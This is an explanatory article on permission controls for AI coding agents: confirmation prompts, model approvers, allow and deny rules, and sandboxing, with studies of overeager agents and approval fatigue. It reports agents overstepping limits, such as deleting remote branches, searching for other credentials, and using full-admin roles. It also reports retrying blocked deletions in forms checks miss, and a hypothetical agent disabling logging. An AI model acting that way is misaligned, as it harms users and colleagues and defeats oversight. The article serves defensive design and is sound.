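# Permission and approval models for tool-using AI agents: confirmation prompts, allowlists and sandboxing compared

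## What a permission system controls and what can go wrong

A permission system for an AI agent is the set of controls, outside the language model, that determine which of the model's proposed actions run on a computer and what those actions can reach. An agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing tool calls and reading their results in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to act, such as running a shell command, editing a file or fetching a web page. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, receives each tool call and decides whether to run it. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and the open-source OpenHands are harnesses for programming work.

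Developers start tool-using agents in a project directory (the workspace), often on a machine that also stores their passwords and credentials for company servers. An agent that can run a test suite can usually also delete a directory. The permission system has to let the tests run while protecting the directory, preferably without asking the user about every step.

### One request, from prompt to operating system

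*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about a setting in which a second model approves actions, describes an incident from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in git, the version-control system. Local branches are stored on the user's own disk, and remote ones on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

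Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle behind such a command. The harness sends the model the user's request along with standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs any calls and returns their output to the model, which answers again, and the loop ends when an answer contains no tool call. Cleaning up branches takes at least two rounds, one to list them and one to delete them. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* likewise describes the Codex harness as supplying the loop and the logic that executes actions.

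The delete command is only text until the harness acts on it, and it is easiest to stop before then. A deny rule, a stored pattern that refuses matching actions, could block it. So could a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse this one action, or a model-based approver, a separate model call that allows or blocks the action in the user's place. All of these checks work outside the model that proposed the command. Anthropic's documentation of permission rules states that the harness enforces them, and that instructions in a prompt "shape what Claude tries to do" without changing what the harness permits. Writing "never delete remote branches" in the project's instruction file would have made the command less likely but would not have removed the agent's ability to run it.

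The agent's loop continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message in place of the command's output and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a check recognizes only one way of writing a deletion command, the model may therefore attempt the same deletion in a form the check doesn't recognize.

Once the command starts, the operating system runs it under the user's account. A sandbox can still limit what the process can read, write or contact. Anthropic distinguishes sandboxing from permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks before an action. The delete command would have failed, even with the user's approval, if it had lacked a network route to the git server or a credential that the server accepted. The user can also press a key to cancel a running tool call, but deleting a few branches takes less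 time than most people need to react.

Once an action has run, the only remaining option is to reverse it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can return to the earlier state (a rollback). According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, these checkpoints cover only file changes, not actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. If the agent deletes a branch on a shared server, the harness has no copy to restore, though a colleague may still have the commits on a laptop.

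In the branch example, Anthropic wants its approver to block the command before it runs because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only local branches. The approver's early default rules, some of which software developer Simon Willison reprinted on his blog, list remote-branch deletion as a destructive git action, alongside force-pushing, which overwrites shared history.

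### Authority and authorization

The agent could delete the branches without any security mechanism failing, because it was using the user's credential, which allowed the deletion. The problem is that "permission" can mean either what a credential allows or what the user has approved, and the two can differ.

Authority is what a process can do, meaning which files its account can open, which servers it can contact and which credentials it can present. Anthropic describes Claude Code's authority outside a sandbox very broadly, as the ability to run any command the user could run. Authorization is what the user meant to allow. The user states some of it in the conversation but leaves much of it unsaid.

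Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turn the distinction into a formal test. Let Σ be the state of the environment (files, running processes, network connections, git data), let A be the set of actions that the prompt authorizes explicitly or by implication, and let R be a list of sensitive places such as key directories and command histories. An action *op* is then overeager when

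op ∉ A and (Δ_write(op) ≠ ∅ or Δ_read(op) ∩ R ≠ ∅)

where Δ_write(op) is whatever the action changes in Σ and Δ_read(op) is whatever it reads there. In words, the action lies outside what the user authorized, and it either alters something or reads something sensitive. An agent that merely considers a deletion does not meet the definition, and neither does one that opens an ordinary file it had no need of.

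The formula is simple because it leaves open the hard part, which is determining A. "Clean up old branches" surely covers deleting some local branches that nobody needs, but two engineers on the same team might disagree about whether it covers a colleague's stale branch on the server. Anthropic's approver uses a deliberately narrow interpretation. It treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction to act.

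Sandboxes and restricted credentials limit an agent's authority, regardless of what the user meant. Confirmation prompts and model-based approvers try to establish authorization one action at a time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, argues for limiting authority because a well-intentioned model can still do damage if the surrounding system allows every action, and an attacker who has hijacked the model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. None of the access-control papers in the survey dealt with agents that overstep on harmless requests. This is less surprising than it sounds, because an access rule can allow a process to delete branches, but the operating system has no record of whether the user meant those particular branches.

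### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behavior, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model.

An overeager action serves the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one logged case, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two newer cases in which the approver stopped the agent. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says such actions are hard to catch because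 they involve no hostile reasoning and look like competent problem-solving that has gone too far.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. It may take a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In one logged case, an agent asked to "cancel my job" queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to another person. Anthropic blurs the line between honest mistakes and overeager behavior when it attributes the deletion of remote branches to a misinterpreted instruction and, in the next sentence, to overeagerness. An observer could not tell from the command alone which it was.

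In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. For example, a file in a downloaded project might contain an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address "for validation". If the agent complies, it is carrying out the attacker's task with the user's authority.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Hypothetically, an agent might switch off a server's logging, without any user or attacker prompting it, so that nobody could follow what it did next. Anthropic, writing about its own products, cites no real incident and says it does not currently see the problem in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

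A control blocks an action in the same way whatever caused it, but how well the control works can vary a great deal with the cause. An attacker can study a check and rephrase the attack until it passes, whereas an overeager agent usually proposes the obvious command. Anthropic tuned its approver to overeager behavior and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. Good results on those cases don't show that the approver will catch injected instructions, which need a separate test.

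### Miss rate and false-block rate

Two rates measure how well a check separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions the check lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it stops.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. A check misses 2 of the dangerous actions and blocks 10 of the harmless ones, so its miss rate is 20% (2/10) and its false-block rate is about 1% (10/990). Despite the low false-block rate, 10 of the 18 actions it stops are harmless, because harmless actions are so much more common. Suppose a stricter check misses only 1 dangerous action but blocks 99 harmless ones. The miss rate falls to 10%, and the false-block rate rises to 10%. The check now stops 108 actions, of which 9 are dangerous. It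 catches one more dangerous action than before and blocks 89 more harmless ones.

Sending each of those interruptions to the user also causes approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive because most of the questions concern harmless actions. A check can achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything, so neither rate means much alone.

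By Anthropic's figures, its approver's miss rate varied with the kind of danger tested. The approver let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, about nine of them, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees.

### How often agents overstep on harmless tasks

Estimating risk from a miss rate also requires knowing how often agents propose dangerous actions. Qu and colleagues built Overeager-Bench to measure this for ordinary requests with no attacker involved. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup that holds the only copy of the credentials for a production database. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted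 all five, and would still have passed a test that checked only whether the task was completed.

The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, which the researchers generated by varying 101 hand-written ones. Each contains traps, which are conditions on the recorded commands and files that a specific out-of-scope action would meet. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. A scenario qualifies only if a scripted cautious agent triggers fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. This filter and the accompanying checks rejected only five of 505 candidates, all of them duplicates. The researchers then ran four harnesses with six models (GLM-4.6, MiniMax-M2.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in 15 combinations, for about 7,500 runs in total. They describe the permission gate as disabled, so the results concern what agents do when nothing stops them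 and cannot show how many of these actions a working approver would have allowed.

The paper's best-known result is that agents overstepped more often when the prompt didn't state what the user had consented to. Each of 76 scenarios had two versions of the prompt, identical except that only one included this statement. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% (13 of 76) without it. Removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. A benchmark that spells out the boundaries in its prompts will therefore make agents look more careful than they are with users who don't spell them out.

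The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Qu and colleagues also varied four other features of the scenarios, across the full set of 500, the gap between no stated boundary and an explicit one shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6, too little to distinguish from chance. A repeat of the small experiment with MiniMax-M2.7 and no consent statement gave 6.6%, compared with 21.1% the first time. They treat the 17-point jump as an upper bound for a sensitive group of scenarios.

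The choice of harness made a larger difference. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which the paper describes as asking before it continues. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its low rate does not come from leaving work undone. However, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from asking, because changing the harness also changes the tools and instructions the model receives.

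A rate of this kind counts serious and trivial acts equally. Claude Code had its highest rate with Sonnet 4.6 but set off only 14 of the most severe traps. With GLM-4.6, its rate was less than half as high, but it set off 39 of them. The automatic judge also errs on the strict side. In a sample of 50 runs, it flagged 25, while human annotators ultimately flagged only 19 of those and no others. The disputed verdicts were all in one category, unsafe handling of files that may change between being checked and being used.

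*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by an overlapping team, found overeager behavior in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, a higher rate than in the first. It tested the same four harnesses with five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2), with 500 runs for each pair. Rates ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. Each range in the table covers the models that the study ran in that harness.

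| Harness | Overeager-Bench, range | SNARE, range | SNARE, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 5.4–23.2% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.8% | 6.4–25.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–16.9% | 4.8–18.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 22.6–57.2% | 36.2% |

OpenHands is the most restrained harness in one study and the least restrained in the other. SNARE's counting rule probably explains part of the difference. It flags a run if a trap fires or if the run adds or removes any file that the task did not call for, so a leftover scratch file can be enough. The researchers concede that this catches changes a user would have accepted. Model versions and some settings also differ between the studies. Both studies found that the harness accounts for more of the variation than the model does (56% against 21% in SNARE, with the rest due to particular pairings of harness and model),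 but neither supports a ranking of the products.

Both sets of scenarios are designed to tempt the agent, and SNARE goes further. Its software steers part of each pair's runs toward the kinds of scenario that have already produced overstepping. It also adds pressure to the requests, with details such as a demo in five minutes, a note that the message comes from the chief technology officer, or a bait file containing a key. One of the stock phrases invites the agent to "clean up anything else", which a reasonable person could read as authorization. Qu and colleagues therefore call their figure an elicitation rate and say it does not estimate how common the behavior is in normal use.

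The nearest available figures for real work come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those where the approver did. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged them for review. Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions the pipeline flags, so these percentages cannot be converted into rates for ordinary work.

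## Confirmation prompts and how well people review them

New Claude Code sessions used confirmation prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic then began switching new sessions to approval by a second model, partly because of what it had learned about how people answer prompts.

### Trigger, display, answer and duration

Agent harnesses differ in when they ask for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version of Claude Code that could read files freely but asked before changing a file or running any command except harmless ones such as `echo`, which prints text, and `cat`, which displays a file. Codex asks less often because a sandbox confines it. In its default mode, it edits files in a set directory and runs local commands without asking, and prompts only when an action would go beyond those limits, for example by using the network. *Auto-review of agent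 actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions crossed that boundary. With manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted somebody.

A confirmation prompt for a shell command normally shows the command line, and a prompt for an edit shows a diff of the lines to be removed and added. Some harnesses also have a planning mode, in which the agent describes the steps it intends to take and the user approves the description before the work starts.

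The basic answers to a confirmation prompt are to allow or to refuse. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about allowing and refusing agents' requests. One had refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session, and the agent then stopped asking and kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for refusing one action, such as reading the password file, and for ruling out an approach, such as anything that needs the password.

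An approval can last for one action, for the rest of the session, or permanently, in which case it becomes a stored allow rule. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI both let the user choose between a single approval and a longer one. A longer approval saves clicks by answering requests the agent has not made yet. Suppose a user sees the agent push code to their own branch and allows that command for the session. If the approval covers the command regardless of its destination, it also covers a later push to a branch the whole team uses. Anthropic found that its model-based approver made a similar error when it treated the user's consent to one action as consent to a later one that only resembled it.

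Repeated approvals are also weak evidence of what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues point out that people click "allow" out of fatigue or because a deadline is close, so a system that learns from past approvals may learn how the user acts when tired or rushed. It helps if users can edit or revoke earlier permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that most of the commercial agents allow this but few of the research systems do.

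### Effects that the prompt does not show

The user approves a command, but its effects may depend on files that the prompt doesn't display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. The command is the same whether the script installs a library or empties a directory. It also stays the same after the agent edits the script, so a session-long approval covers versions of the file that didn't exist when the user agreed.

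The same work identifies problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let every action run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). Some of those commands were long, and a long one-line command can be very hard to interpret even when it is complete.

Other effects depend on the state of the machine or of a remote server. In the branch-cleaning case from Anthropic's log, the user would have needed to know which branches on the server matched the agent's pattern at that moment, and who owned them. A diff is easier to judge because it shows exactly what will change in the file, but not what the changed code will do when it runs.

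### How often users approve

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes such a high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewing model, which is presumably not affected by boredom, approves around 99% of the actions that reach it. When nearly all requests are harmless, careful and careless reviewers have almost the same approval rate, and the difference between them is in how they handle the few dangerous requests.

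The contrast with plans may mean that people review plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject one. They may prefer another library or want the work done in a different order, and a single shell command seldom raises such choices. The 39% figure shows that many users read plans closely enough to object, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

Many users turn off some or all prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had used bypass mode, in which actions run without permission prompts, or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many of the people who found prompts most tiresome, at least for the sessions in which they had turned prompts off.

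### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure directly how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Once per session, an obviously dangerous command replaced a prompt's real text, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

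The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). A second model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

With a sample this large, chance would shift the 13.6% catch rate by only about two percentage points in either direction. Some testers may have understood a destructive command and approved it anyway, because nothing they owned was at risk in a throwaway environment. Developers have more to lose on their own machines. But the testers also had reasons to be unusually careful, since they knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In real work, a deletion that goes too far can look like routine cleanup. The catch rate among working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

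The evidence on fatigue is weaker because each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than showing the same person growing careless. The comparison is fair if the command's position was random, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it was. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

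Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused prompts for harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, their 5% refusal rate for dangerous ones late in a session was hardly better than chance.

Anthropic sells the alternative to manual review and published these results in the announcement that made that alternative the default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands or include the data, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Even so, prompts would look like a dependable safeguard only if the result were wrong by a very large margin, because testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when fatigue should have been lowest.

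### A better result under different conditions

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 participants had to allow or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending around eight seconds on each decision.

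Their answers varied with the action. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. But 88% of the time, they let it call the airport unasked to confirm a flight, probably because the call seemed helpful. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to expect trouble, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts. Yan's sessions were also short, and the prompts described each action in everyday language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved, while a developer has to work out the consequences from a command line. The studies differ in too many ways to show which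 of these mattered most, but together they suggest that how well people review prompts depends heavily on the conditions.

### What developers report and how they behave

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a questionnaire, and 107 developers answered the part about their own habits with permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee recalled worrying about permissions at first, but said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". More than three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests.

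Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and compared how they reviewed code with how they approved actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who often approve web requests without close review but examine every deletion. The share who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

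Awareness of the risks was associated with less careful review. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Both surveys relied on self-reports from volunteers.

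People may also misjudge their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that the available checks didn't detect, and sometimes a visible failure. Participants easily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. A dangerous command in a permission prompt resembles a silent defect because nothing fails until the user has approved it.

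Evidence that reviewers' behavior changes over time comes from code review, where a person decides whether a project should accept a proposed change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agent-written changes by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during that period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality and cannot rule out that approvals rose because the agents improved.

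Experienced users may also be shifting their attention from approving each action to watching the agent for mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching for mistakes suits a long task with many recoverable steps, but it is of little use against a single command that deletes something in a fraction of a second.

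### Research on older warnings

Security dialogs caused similar difficulties long before AI agents. Windows User Account Control asks for consent when a program wants administrative rights, browsers warn about certificates they cannot verify, and Android asks whether an app may use the camera or contact list. Salerno and colleagues' review of this literature reports that, in studies of Android permissions, users showed limited attention and comprehension. Research on browser warnings and other security dialogs found that presentation affects how people respond and that repeated exposure can reduce attention, an effect called habituation.

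These results apply only partly to agents. An Android request names one of a limited set of resources, while an agent's request may contain a command that the user has never seen, in a dialog they have seen hundreds of times. Because the dialog is familiar, users are tempted to answer quickly, even though they need to read the command carefully. They also have to decide whether the action fits the task, which they don't have to do with a certificate warning.

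Studies of people who supervise machines identify a second difficulty, watching for rare events. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's essay on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but deprives them of the practice they need to step in. Later research found that reliable automation can make its supervisors complacent, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that people monitor it less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Both conditions apply to a developer who answers a reliable agent's prompts between other tasks. If the same pattern holds for agents, making an agent safer will also make its user less likely to notice a dangerous request.

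An approval log may not show that people are reviewing prompts less carefully, because a reflexive approval and a considered one leave the same record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for human review that cannot keep pace with what agents do, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

### Asking less often

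If reviewers have limited attention, asking them about harmless actions wastes it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) develops this argument by comparing two hypothetical guards, one that asks the reviewer for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. With the second guard, routine requests use up the reviewer's attention, so the reviewer approves a malicious action late in the series by reflex. A guard that flags more actions can therefore protect the user less, even if it flags the dangerous one.

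Designers can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reported 84% fewer in internal use after a sandbox confined the agent's commands. It didn't report whether people reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully, and Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they did. For a second group in that study, a model approved eight of the 11 necessary actions automatically and asked the participant about the other three and all seven actions that overreached. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

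| Group in Yan's study | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked overall | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model filtered some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Set own rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 s |

The first two groups saw the same seven overreaching actions, but the first also saw 11 harmless prompts and the second only three. The second group blocked no more of the overreach than the first, and slightly less in the raw figures. The third group did worst, mainly because its rules left most decisions to later prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Those who most disliked an action could rule it out with "never", so the people who still saw a prompt about it were probably more tolerant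 of it to begin with. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, so assignment to it was not fully randomized.

Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the fatigue argument. The trend in Anthropic's tester study supports that argument, with the reservations above. But the study also suggests that if removing routine prompts merely kept people as attentive as the testers were early in a session, they would still refuse only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often saves time, but nobody has yet shown that it makes people review the remaining prompts reliably.

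### Reviewing plans and intermediate results

A plan lets the user correct the agent's direction before it starts work, which is the correction developers most often want to make. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% named risky or destructive commands as a reason.

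When a user approves a plan, the agent still chooses the commands. A plan can reasonably include "Remove stale branches", but the agent could still delete a colleague's work while carrying it out. The user could ask for the plan to list the branches, but the agent often discovers such details only after it has started. A harness that treats approval of a plan as approval of every later action would bring back the problem of long-lasting approvals in a broader form. Among developers who had stepped in over unrequested changes, 59% wanted the agent to check in again when it departs from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

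Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested reviews placed within a task. They first watched eight people supervise agents. In a recurring sequence, users confirmed whether the result was right, diagnosed where it went wrong, corrected that step, and had the agent redo the rest. Checking after every step wastes time on correct work, but if users check only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step has a 5% chance of error, for example, the chance of finishing without an error is about 60% over ten steps and 21% over 30. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimize the expected time to a correct result.

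In a trial with 48 participants, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time on average. This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can work better than a single late one for getting tasks done. It is weak evidence on dangerous actions, because the participants reviewed steps that the agent had already carried out. Such a check can limit the damage from a wrong hotel booking, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

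### Showing consequences and marking irreversible actions

A prompt could describe what an action will do instead of only quoting the command. For `python3 setup.py`, it might list the files the script would change, if the harness can identify them before the real run. Yan got relatively good results with prompts of this type, but all three groups received them, so the study can't show how much they helped. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Having something concrete to examine may make developers more careful, or careful developers may be more likely to inspect diffs.

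Users may not fully review long explanations. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary. If the agent writes the summary, an attacker who has redirected the agent may influence what the user reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes checking such summaries against the raw record of what the agent did. A summary shown before the action runs would need a similar check against the actual command.

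Several proposals would reserve a special form of confirmation for irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt state whether and how the user can undo the action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if recovery is difficult. For harder cases, Amazon's Bedrock Agents let the person change the details of an action before it runs, instead of only approving or rejecting it.

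Research on browser warnings shows that presentation affects what people do, which gives some reason to expect that a distinctive prompt for irreversible actions would help. Yan's figures suggest that changing the wording alone may not be enough, since 35% of participants approved permanently deleting a timesheet, the same share that approved reading the user's bank transactions or buying travel insurance. No experiment described here has compared a distinctive prompt with an ordinary one. The distinctive prompt would also have to stay rare, because users who saw it for every minor deletion would have the same reason to stop reading it as they have with ordinary prompts.

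### Human review of high-stakes changes

In the announcement that reported the tester study, Anthropic still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It had earlier conceded that switching to its approver was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action. The tester study measured people answering a stream of prompts during other work, so it doesn't show how well an engineer would review a single database change after setting aside ten minutes to examine it before it goes live.

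That engineer also knows things that no check outside the conversation can fully recover: what the request meant, which systems are shared, and whether a colleague is relying on the old data. Anthropic examined its approver's misses and found that the model had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. A user who understands the proposed action can say directly whether they consent.

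High stakes don't always lead to careful review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described giving up on reading the agent's output when a delivery was three hours away. An organization that wants production changes reviewed carefully has to protect time for it, for example by having a second person make the decision outside the coding session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that this person have the expertise to judge the work and gain nothing from approving it. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents already required additional human review for high-risk changes. A developer working alone can make such changes personally instead of letting the agent do it, as some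 of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they preferred to do with deletions and system settings.

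## Allowlists and denylists

Developers who tire of approving the same command can store their answer as a rule. An allowlist contains rules that permit actions, and a denylist contains rules that block them. The harness applies these rules by comparing text, so it checks the five-hundredth command the same way as the first. However, a rule matches only the actions its author anticipated, in the forms the author expected.

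### How a rule matches an action

The broadest rules name a whole tool. If a user of Claude Code denies `Bash`, the tool that runs shell commands, the harness hides it from the model, which then can't call it. A narrower rule adds a pattern in parentheses. According to Anthropic's documentation, `Bash(git log *)` matches any command that starts with `git log`, because the asterisk stands for any text. `Read(./.env)` matches a file that often holds passwords, and `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` matches pages on one web domain but not on its subdomains.

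Small differences in a pattern can change what a rule covers. `Bash(ls *)` covers the command that lists files, while `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers `lsof`, a different program. In a path, a single leading slash doesn't mean the top of the disk, as it normally does on Linux and macOS. In a developer's personal settings, the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory and leaves the project's `secrets` folder readable. The mistake is easy to miss because the rule is valid.

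Codex compares a rule with the start of a command, word by word. OpenAI's *Rules* gives a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, as an example. The rule still matches if options follow those three words, but not if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. Whoever writes a rule can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match it. Codex tests these examples when it loads the file, so a faulty pattern can be found before an agent relies on it.

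A shell also accepts several commands on one line. In `npm test && npm publish`, the second command runs if the first succeeds. If a harness compared only the start of the line with its rules, an agent allowed to run a project's tests could also publish the project. Claude Code therefore splits the line and requires permission for every part. A deny rule takes effect if any part matches, even inside a loop.

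Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and a few connecting symbols. If the line uses variables, wildcards or redirection into a file, Codex treats the whole script as a single command. A rule that allows one part of the script then doesn't apply, which is the cautious result. A rule that forbids one part doesn't apply either, so a prompt or the sandbox has to stop that part.

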